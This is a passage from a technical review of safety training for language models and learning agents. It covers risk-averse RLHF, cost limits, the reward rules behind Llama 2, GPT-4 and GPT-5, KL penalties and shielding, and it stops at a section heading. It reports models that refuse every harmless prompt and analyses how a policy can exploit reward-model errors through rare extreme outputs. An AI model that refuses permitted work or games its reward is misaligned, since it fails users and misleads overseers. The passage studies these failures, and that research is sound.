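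The model's outputs became only slightly less diverse. In the film task, the share of distinct words fell from 0.887 to 0.874, and the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.966. The team also checked that the model was not raising its reward by repeating a word like "great", and found that it wrote about as many tokens as the ordinary RLHF model, or more, throughout training. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. But the team measured it on a fixed set of real positive reviews, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model's own writing reads.

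In one less reassuring example, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the prompt breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model's continuation calls the acting fantastic and adds that the writer would watch the film over and over. The classifier scored the prompt at −2.99 and the continuation at +0.69, but the continuation makes no sense after such a negative opening. A negative film review isn't a severe harm either, so the sentiment task mostly tests whether the method can raise a score on difficult inputs.

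The risk-averse model also did better on average over all prompts. With GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the average film score rose from 1.01 under ordinary RLHF to 1.24, while the score on the worst prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11. On web text with GPT-2, the average rose from 4.29 to 4.58. A cautious objective should normally give up some average reward, so ordinary RLHF had evidently not reached the best possible average. My best guess is that it fell short because the model had little left to learn from easy prompts. That would make the risk-averse method as much a way of concentrating on hard examples as a form of caution.

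The GPT-J result comes from a single run under tight hardware limits. Each batch held only 8 prompts, the run covered about 70% of the training data before reaching a 24-hour limit, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 served as the substitute reference model for the KL penalty.

Concentrating training on hard examples can improve capability as easily as safety. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise, the worst outputs are wrong answers, and a quantile objective directs training towards problems the model can't yet solve. That may improve its reasoning, but it does nothing to prevent harm. A strict CVaR objective would also suffer from blindness to success here, since the rewards are only 0 and 1.

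### Which outputs count as the worst

A language model's output depends on the prompt and on chance, so "the worst 5%" can mean several things. Suppose a harmful answer scores −10 and any other answer scores 0. Model P always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 20, like a model that tells anyone who asks how to make poison. Model Q has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt, like a model that occasionally abuses a user for no reason.

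| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of all answers, pooled over prompts | −10 | −10 |
| Worst 5% of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | −0.5 | −10 |
| Average answer to the worst 5% of prompts | −10 | −0.5 |

Chaudhary and colleagues train on answers pooled across prompts, with one answer per prompt. They report results on the worst prompts, which they choose by scoring the prompts before the model answers. A model like Q, which fails rarely but can fail on any prompt, would therefore look fairly safe in their results table.

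Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the tail of the answers to each prompt. They attribute the same objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, but a batch with one answer per prompt has no separate tail for each prompt. Averaging the per-prompt tails lets 19 harmless prompts offset a dangerous one, which is how Model P scores only −0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of offsetting.

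### An adjustable risk level

Risk-averse RLHF fixes α before training, so a developer who wants a different degree of caution has to train another model. Liu and colleagues, at Tulane University, train one model that takes α as an input:

maximise the average, over risk levels α and prompts x, of CVaR_α( G(x, y) )

Here G is the reward minus the KL penalty, and y is the model's answer to x at risk level α. The method samples several answers to each prompt. A small second network predicts where the tail begins for each prompt and risk level, and this prediction serves as the threshold w in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

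The model needs a way to respond to the risk level α. Putting α in the prompt worked less well than changing the network's parameters. The preferred version keeps five small sets of adjustments to the attention layers, which a gating network blends according to α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and about 8% to the training time.

They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. The table shows results for Pythia-70M on two tasks. The harm score is the negative of a Beaver cost model's output, and the sentiment score is the probability that a review is positive. Both are averages over the worst fraction α, and higher is better.

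| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate risk-averse model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

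The single adjustable model performed almost as well as the separately trained ones. On the harm task, the separate models won 52% to 56% of comparisons judged by Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google.

The case for adjusting α is weaker on harm than on sentiment. On harm, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored within 0.1 of the best separate model at all four test levels, so a developer could use it at every level. On sentiment, the α = 0.1 model fell further behind, scoring 0.79 against 0.91 at α = 0.8, although the standard deviations there were around 0.25. These scores don't measure helpfulness, and avoiding a loss of helpfulness is the main reason a developer might want a less cautious model.

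Liu and colleagues also report comparable results for Pythia-2.8B and Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They acknowledge that there is no settled procedure for choosing α, and that a user could deliberately set it to make the model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend that developers restrict α to a tested range, log the chosen values, and add outside filters and human oversight.

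### A limit on the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models but replaces the limit on average cost. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new model's costs with a reference model's at every quantile. If the new model's costs are lower at every quantile, including the median and the 90th percentile, the reference's costs stochastically dominate the new model's. The new model is then less likely to exceed any given level of cost.

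Full dominance is a demanding condition, so the method uses a softer one:

average over quantiles q of max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) ) ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and κ is the required improvement. Weighting the quantiles can emphasize the tail. Equal weights give the average cost. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α, and zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. Other schemes raise the weight gradually towards the worst end.

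This condition is weaker than it looks because it depends only on the quantiles where cost fell. The table compares five answers from a reference model with five from each of two new models, sorted by cost. The experiments used κ = 10.

| Model | Costs of the five answers | Average cost | Counted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | 0 | |
| New model 1 | −18, −14, −10, −6, −2 | −10 | 10 |
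| New model 2 | −24, −20, −16, −12, 30 | −8.4 | 12.8 |

New model 2 easily meets the condition, although its worst answer is far more harmful than before. It would fail Safe RLHF's limit of −10 on average cost. With equal weights, any model that lowers average cost by κ also satisfies the RAD condition, but the reverse isn't true. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds fully only when no quantile gets worse, and say that such losses typically approach zero by the end of training. The tail weights help because gains on easy answers no longer count, but a model can still make up for worse results in one part of the tail with better results in another.

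Training works by sampling answers from the model, estimating the quantiles of their costs, and giving each answer a bonus for every quantile it stays below. A smoothing technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible, makes the comparison differentiable.

They started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10. The next table gives the share of answers to BeaverTails prompts that the cost model judged safe. It also gives the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful in these comparisons.

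| Method | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 55% | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

The versions that put more weight on the tail look better than Safe RLHF, by 3 or 4 percentage points on BeaverTails and by up to 10 on HarmBench, but the CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the standard deviation across the three training runs. Equal weights brought no gain, and a version that targeted a single quantile reached only 88%.

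The CVaR version behaved as a tail objective should, with a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF and a higher average cost, and the reward model scored its answers as less helpful. But the tail consists of the answers with the worst learned scores, and the cost model that produced those scores also guided the training. The independent check, by GPT-4o-mini, compared answers only on harmfulness, so a model that refused every HarmBench prompt would do very well on it.

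### Mistakes in the tail

A learned score contains errors, and CVaR magnifies them because it can give an outcome up to 1/α times its normal weight. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of answer 5 points too low, and the language model gives such answers once in 1,000 times. The error lowers the average score by 0.005. If those answers all lie in the worst 1%, the error lowers the CVaR at α = 1% by 0.5, which is 100 times as much.

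Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse a case where an adversary flips some of the human labels. In each of K episodes, the learner compares its result with a fixed reference and receives one label, and the adversary can flip at most C labels in total. They bound the learner's regret, meaning its total shortfall in CVaR against the best policy. Apart from smaller terms, the bound grows with

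(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α

Here d is the number of features in the reward, and κ describes how clearly preferences reflect differences in reward (it is unrelated to the κ in RAD). The first part comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from the flipped labels. Lowering α from 100% to 5% multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second by 20. Lowering it from 100% to 0.1% multiplies them by about 32 and 1,000.

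These are upper bounds, so the actual damage may be smaller. The theory also assumes a reward that is linear in known features, which is far simpler than a neural reward model. The proposed remedy gives less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still poor. It sets each weight before the label arrives. In simulations with four kinds of attack, it consistently reduced regret.

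This matters for language models even without an adversary, because cost models score some harmless answers as harmful and crowdworkers often disagree. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is really harmful and the reward model gives an equally low score to one harmless answer in 100. About ten of every eleven lowest-scoring answers would then be harmless, so training on the lowest-scoring 1% (α = 1%) would mainly teach the model to avoid harmless answers.

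### One output in a million

An output with a probability of one in a million turns up at least once in 100,000 samples with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Chaudhary and colleagues generated 24,832 continuations in their film review run. If an output occurs once in a million samples, a run of that size has a 2.5% chance of producing it at least once. A 95% chance would take about three million samples. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce the output about 100 times daily.

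Sampling a rare, severe output once would not be enough, because it would share a single update with the other continuations in the batch. The objective is also not very sensitive to such an output. At α = 20%, an output with a probability of one in a million makes up five millionths of the tail, so even a cost of 100 changes the CVaR by only 0.0005. The smallest α that Chaudhary and colleagues or Liu and colleagues tested was 10%. A much smaller α would leave hardly any examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues' bound on the error in one of their gradients also grows with 1/α², so going from 10% to 0.1% makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

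Developers can partly overcome the rarity of harmful outputs by choosing prompts that make them more likely. If a prompt raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in 100, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Chaudhary and colleagues made 30% of their toxicity training data toxic, and the Safe RLHF team added successful attacks to its prompts. Both approaches require someone to know or find the prompts that produce harmful outputs.

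### Estimating outputs that nobody has sampled

Language models have an advantage over robots. If the harmful output is a specific text, a developer can compute its probability after a given prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query elicits an unwanted behaviour, and base their forecast on how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −ln p by roughly the same factor, where p is that highest probability.

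Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001% and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.01%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The table extends the pattern.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries, and probably never saw the behaviour, would forecast that one query in a million elicits it about 6.5% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

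The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test set, but people looking for a jailbreak won't. It also works only for behaviours that the developer has thought to define. It estimates the risk but doesn't reduce it. That takes a further step, such as adding the queries most likely to produce those behaviours to the training prompts.

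## How released language models are trained to avoid harm

Most experiments with cost limits and tail objectives were run at universities on small models. Several developers of widely used chat models have published how they score harm in training. A scoring rule can cap the average amount of harm (a limit), deduct points for harm, which extra helpfulness can win back (a weight), or ignore helpfulness once an answer is harmful enough (a gate).

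### Llama 2's switch

Meta trained the chat versions of its open Llama 2 models with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each scoring an answer between 0 and 1. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the training used only one of the two scores for each answer:

R = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. On a tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, however unhelpful the answer is. On an untagged prompt, the reward is the safety score if that score is below the threshold, and the helpfulness score if it is above. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 therefore gets 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, a higher safety score does not increase the reward.

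Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 after checking it on a safety test set. Of the answers that scored below it, 89% were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. If untagged prompts resemble that test set, nearly half of the unsafe answers to them would score above the threshold and receive a helpfulness score.

Severity affects the reward only indirectly. The team converted the scores to log odds, which have no lower limit, and then rescaled them to a common spread. Before rescaling, a safety score of 0.01 becomes −4.6 and a score of 0.0001 becomes −9.2. An answer can therefore lose more and more reward as the safety model becomes surer that people would reject it. As with InstructGPT, that certainty doesn't measure how much damage the answer could do.

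### Rules with fitted weights

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a set of GPT-4 classifiers to supply an additional reward during RLHF. The classifiers judged answers against a written rubric. One rubric sorts answers into refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content, and safe answers that don't refuse. The extra reward went to refusals on prompts that asked for harmful content and to answers on prompts known to be safe. The report's safety section mentions that OpenAI computed optimal weights for the classifiers but gives no values. According to the report, the safety work as a whole reduced the tendency to answer requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5.

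OpenAI published a fuller recipe a year later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a reward model that learned only from helpfulness rankings and add a weighted sum:

total reward = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a grading model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, for instance that it contains a short apology or judgemental language. The weights come from a separate fitting step. Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the paper, had led the work on constrained policy optimisation seven years earlier, but this recipe contains no constraint.

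1. Researchers write rules that rank kinds of answers. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief polite refusal ranks highest, a judgemental or incoherent refusal ranks lower, and the requested content ranks lowest.
2. A language model writes four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, chosen to cover those ranks.
3. The fitting adjusts the weights until the total reward puts the answers in the right order, with a gap of at least 1 point between a better answer and a worse one.
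4. Researchers check the result on held-out answers and change the set-up if the total reward still ranks bad answers above good ones.

The gap in step 3 comes from the loss function, max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), which is zero once R(better) exceeds R(worse) by at least 1. A hateful joke and advice on a violent crime can both score one point below a clumsy refusal, and the loss does not push the advice any lower. The rules therefore rank harm below bad manners but don't measure how much worse it is.

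The weights on these rewards stay fixed during reinforcement learning, whereas the multiplier in Safe RLHF rises whenever measured harm exceeds the limit. There is also no target rate of harmful answers for adjusting the weights. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the team set the weights to enforce the safety preferences without affecting the total reward more than necessary. OpenAI had used such rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini.

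Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Experienced researchers judged the answers for the first two columns of the table. An automatic grader judged those for the last column, which covers 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

| Training data or reward | No disallowed content | Safe prompts answered | No disallowed content, WildChat |
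|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rankings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Plus human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary score, which balances the first two columns, is 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the model with human safety rankings. It weights harmful answers and needless refusals roughly equally. The ranking reverses if the percentage of harmful answers counts five times as much as the percentage of needless refusals. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-based model also gave disallowed content about 20 times as often as the other model. Someone worried about rare severe harm could reasonably prefer the model with human safety rankings.

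The human rankings were hard to get right, though. After a first run with them, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the team's evaluation, because the data held too few examples of refusals with low scores. The robot ant with too high a penalty for cost failed in much the same way. Raising the share of prompts that call for refusal made the model safer but more prone to needless refusals, so the mix of prompts acts as a further weight alongside the fitted ones.

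### Safety multiplied by helpfulness

OpenAI changed the formula again for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a question about circuits for igniting fireworks. The earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same information was requested more bluntly.

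The new training scores the answer and leaves intent mostly aside. For each safety-related prompt, one reward model gives a helpfulness score h and another gives a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and

r = h × s

A fully compliant answer gets s = 1, a severe or clear-cut violation gets s = 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a value in between. A refusal can also score on helpfulness if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative.

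Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints. The product is zero when s = 0 and, above that, scales the reward for helpfulness in proportion to s. It sets no limit on expected harm, so it is not a constraint in the CMDP sense.

The table applies simplified versions of the published rules to four possible answers to a borderline question. The scores are invented. The "subtract" column subtracts 1 − s from the helpfulness score, as a simplified weighted sum.

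| Answer | h | s | Switch, ordinary prompt | Switch, tagged prompt | Subtract | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detailed, with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On an ordinary prompt the switch ranks the minor violation first, because 0.5 is well above the threshold. On a tagged prompt it gives the curt refusal and the useful overview the same score. Subtracting and multiplying both rank the overview first, but the result of subtracting depends on the weight. If the deduction is half as large, the minor violation scores 0.65 and ranks first.

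Multiplying a reply's helpfulness score by its safety score grades minor violations sensibly but gives all serious ones a 0. Instructions that could kill one person therefore score the same as instructions that could kill thousands, and the same as a harmless but useless reply.

The product is also still averaged over answers. Suppose a model that always gives the overview earns 0.6. A bolder style earns 1.0 in 19 answers out of 20 and commits a severe violation in the twentieth, which earns 0, for an average of 0.95. Training favours the bolder style, and would do so until violations reached 40% of answers. The worst 5% of answers average 0.6 with the cautious style and 0 with the bold one, so an objective based on CVaR at that level would favour the cautious style. If the model can learn to recognise the twentieth case in advance, ordinary training will teach it to be careful there, so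 the difficulty is with violations it can't foresee.

The measured results are good, including on severity. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version, and fell by half from o3 to GPT-5.

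In a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk, a reasoning model graded how harmful the unsafe answers were. It graded 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. The o4-mini-like pair allows a cleaner comparison, and the new version's unsafe answers were also milder there. The new version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to lower-severity failures.

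### What a KL penalty rewards

Llama 2's training also included the usual KL penalty, with a weight β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Meta said the penalty made training steadier and reduced exploitation of the reward model. The penalty does not depend on how harmful an answer is, and deriving the best policy under it shows which answers it favours.

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, ρ(y) its probability under the reference model, and π(y) its probability under the model in training.

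1. The objective is the sum over answers of π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ].
2. Let Z be the reference model's average of e^(r/β), and define a new policy π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes its probabilities add up to 1.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β log Z.
4. Put this into step 1. The ρ terms cancel, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).
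5. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and the best achievable value is

β log E_ρ[ e^(r/β) ]

When a cost penalty is folded into the reward, the formula for π* lets the one-shot method and Chittepu and colleagues find their multipliers in advance. The best value under the penalty for departing from the reference model equals Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, −(1/γ) log E[e^(−γR)], with γ = −1/β. A larger γ means more caution, and a negative γ describes someone who seeks risk. At β = 0.05, a common setting, γ is −20. The best value is therefore what a strongly risk-seeking person would think a random answer from the reference model is worth, and it depends more on the highest-scoring answers as β gets smaller.

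In the next table, β is 1. Half of the reference model's answers score 0, 49% score 1, and the remaining 1% are one kind of harmful answer.

| Score of the harmful answer | Best achievable value | Share of harmful answers in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.605 | effectively zero |
| −10 | 0.605 | 1 in 4 million |
| +10 (the reward model is mistaken) | 5.40 | 99% |

In the first two rows, the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, so the ideal policy almost never produces them. The penalty works against this by pulling those answers back towards their original 1%. In the last row, the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a top score, and that answer dominates the policy even though it was rare to begin with.

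### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this kind of mistake in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They treat the learned reward as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error, and examine how the errors' sizes are distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline.

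It has been proved that if the reference model's scores have a heavy upper tail, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the reference model gives an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t². A new model matches it except that it gives such answers with probability 10/t.

| t | Share of extreme answers | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
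|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

The second model behaves like the reference 99,999 times out of 100,000. At β = 0.05 its penalty is less than 0.00001 points, while its gain is 20 points. If the extreme scores come from errors, the model is no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that the extreme answers would be harmful, but the penalty would not prevent them if they were.

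The result reverses for light-tailed errors. If they are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets true usefulness grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was very improbable, so a chat model using it 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of about 13, while gaining only 0.026 in average reward.

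This suggests that the failure described by the theorem was not occurring in those models. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. OpenAI's product of two scores lies between 0 and 1, so an overrated answer can't earn an unlimited reward. But the same bounds limit the penalty for a severe violation. A reward with an upper bound but no lower bound would still prevent unlimited gains and would let a developer penalize the worst answers more heavily, at some risk of making the model too cautious where the safety score is wrong.

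### A limit on drift

Feedback rules that adjust β, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, limit a model's drift from its reference model but do not limit harm. A model can stay close to its reference while its rare failures get worse.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a toy model. A language model can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Under a fixed ceiling on KL divergence, training can still raise the reward by making the exploits more extreme if it offsets the added KL by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of ordinary answers. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality loses less reward. They expect such a model to end up about as useful as its reference model. They did not test this argument, but a limit on the tail of cost would forbid the trade it describes.

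### Reports from 2025 and 2026

None of the reports examined, from Llama 2 to safe-completions, includes a limit on expected harm, a Lagrange multiplier on cost or a risk measure such as CVaR in its reward. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI cite Safe RLHF and its Lagrangian constraint as earlier work on the same trade-off, but they multiply the helpfulness and safety scores instead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises reward models that better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, but does not mention a cost limit.

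The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a related method for an open model, Qwen3-4B. During reinforcement learning, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard scores the model's answers. One version of the method bases the reward only on the classifier's verdict. The team warns that this may teach the model to refuse everything, so a second version combines safety, a helpfulness score from another reward model and a low refusal rate in one reward. This changes the reward itself, whereas a CMDP would set a limit separate from the reward.

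Yuan and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes preferring answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They interpret this as balancing the two aims implicitly. Such a preference has no separate cost that could be limited. The system card is weak evidence of how Anthropic trained its later models, as is Meta's 2023 recipe for Meta's current ones.

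The published recipes also omit relevant details. The method section of the safe-completions paper does not specify how quickly the safety score falls as a violation gets worse, what share of training prompts concern safety, or whether a KL penalty applies. A developer could have chosen any of these with rare, severe harms in mind, and an outsider would not know.

### Whether weighting is enough

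There is a good case that simple combination rules are enough. The zero-duality-gap result means that, for an ideal policy, every cost limit has a matching penalty weight, so a developer who finds that weight by trial loses little by dropping the multiplier. Pandit and colleagues found in their tests that a reasonable fixed penalty kept safety high. Developers also test each version of a model and can change the penalty weights before the next one, a slow, manual substitute for the multiplier's feedback. Safe-completion training made failures both rarer and milder by grading violations according to severity, without any tail objective.

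In their paper on limits for the whole cost distribution, Chittepu and colleagues, who work on tail objectives, describe Llama 2 and the rule-based rewards as heuristic mixtures of scores. They argue that even Safe RLHF's explicit limit gives no guarantee about the worst outcomes. Academic researchers continue to develop alternatives. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, proposes a limit on the probability that fine-tuning makes a model less safe.

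For harms common enough to show up in testing, the evidence favours the simple rules. There is much less evidence about rarer harms. The main safe-completion evaluation used about 9,000 prompts with four answers to each, or about 36,000 answers per model. A harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would have had about a 3.5% chance of appearing in that test. A fairer trial would train the same model once with the product reward and once with a tail objective, then compare the worst answers that determined attackers could get from each. None of the reports examined contains such a trial.

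## Shields that block unsafe actions

Cost limits and tail objectives change what a policy learns, but the learner usually has to sample accidents before it can learn to avoid them. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. Its designer works out in advance which actions could lead to an accident, so the shield doesn't need examples of accidents. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Shielding came from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications.

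### A rule and a rough model

The designer supplies two things. One is a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", the part of the rule about closing the valve is

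G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a rough model of the environment with a finite number of states. For the tank, it divides the level into 100 bands of one litre and lists how far each valve setting can move the level in a second. The model contains no probabilities and omits the heater. The designer doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the level, so the agent has to learn that by trial and error. The model must include every change in level that can happen in the real tank, but it may also include changes that never happen.

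### The safety game

To build the shield, designers treat control as a game between the agent and the environment. The environment can make any move the model permits, however unlikely, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the method's originators, describes how to solve the game by working backwards.

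1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, some move by the environment can lead to a state already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

The unmarked states are the winning region. In each, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the region. For the hot-water tank, the shield won't open the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

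That game has 602 states. Combining the 100 level bands with the six stages of the valve rule gives 600, and the other two represent a broken valve rule and tank behavior that the model excludes.

### A tank small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the level is a whole number. Levels 1 to 4 are safe, the tank is dry at 0, and it overflows at 5. In one step, an open valve changes the level by 0, +1 or +2, and a closed valve changes it by −1 or 0. The valve can switch at any time.

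| Level | Next level if open | Next level if closed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 1 or 2 | open or closed |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 2 or 3 | closed |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 3 or 4 | closed |

Every safe level has at least one allowed action, so the backward computation stops immediately and all four levels are in the winning region. The agent has a free choice only at level 2.

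If the valve must keep each new setting for two steps, the game's state must also record the current setting and whether the valve is free to change it. The backward computation then marks one state after another.

1. A valve that has just opened must stay open for another step, so levels 3 and 4 are dangerous in that condition.
2. Take a closed valve that is free to change, at level 1. If it stays closed, the tank may run dry. If it opens, the level may reach 3 with another open step to come. Level 1 is therefore dangerous.
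3. At level 2, staying closed may lead to level 1 and opening may lead to level 4, which are both dangerous. At levels 3 and 4, staying closed may lead one level down to a dangerous state, and opening may overflow the tank.
4. Every state with a closed valve is now dangerous, so it is never safe to close the valve. A valve that stays open may eventually overflow the tank.

No state is left, so no controller can guarantee this rule. If level 5 is also safe, there is just enough room, because two open steps from level 1 can raise the level to 5 at most, and the valve can then close. The table shows the allowed settings when the valve is free to change.

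| Level | Valve now open | Valve now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open |
| 2 | open | closed |
| 3 | open or closed | closed |
| 4 | closed | closed |
| 5 | closed | closed |

An open valve can't close at level 2, because the level might fall to 1 and then to 0 before it could open again.

### Listing actions or correcting them

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Some common algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept such a list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a trained policy that can't be retrained. If the agent submits a ranking of several actions, the shield carries out the first safe one.

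When a correcting shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide how to score the agent's original proposal. The designer can penalize the proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent learns to rate the unsafe proposal as highly as the safe replacement.

### What the proof covers

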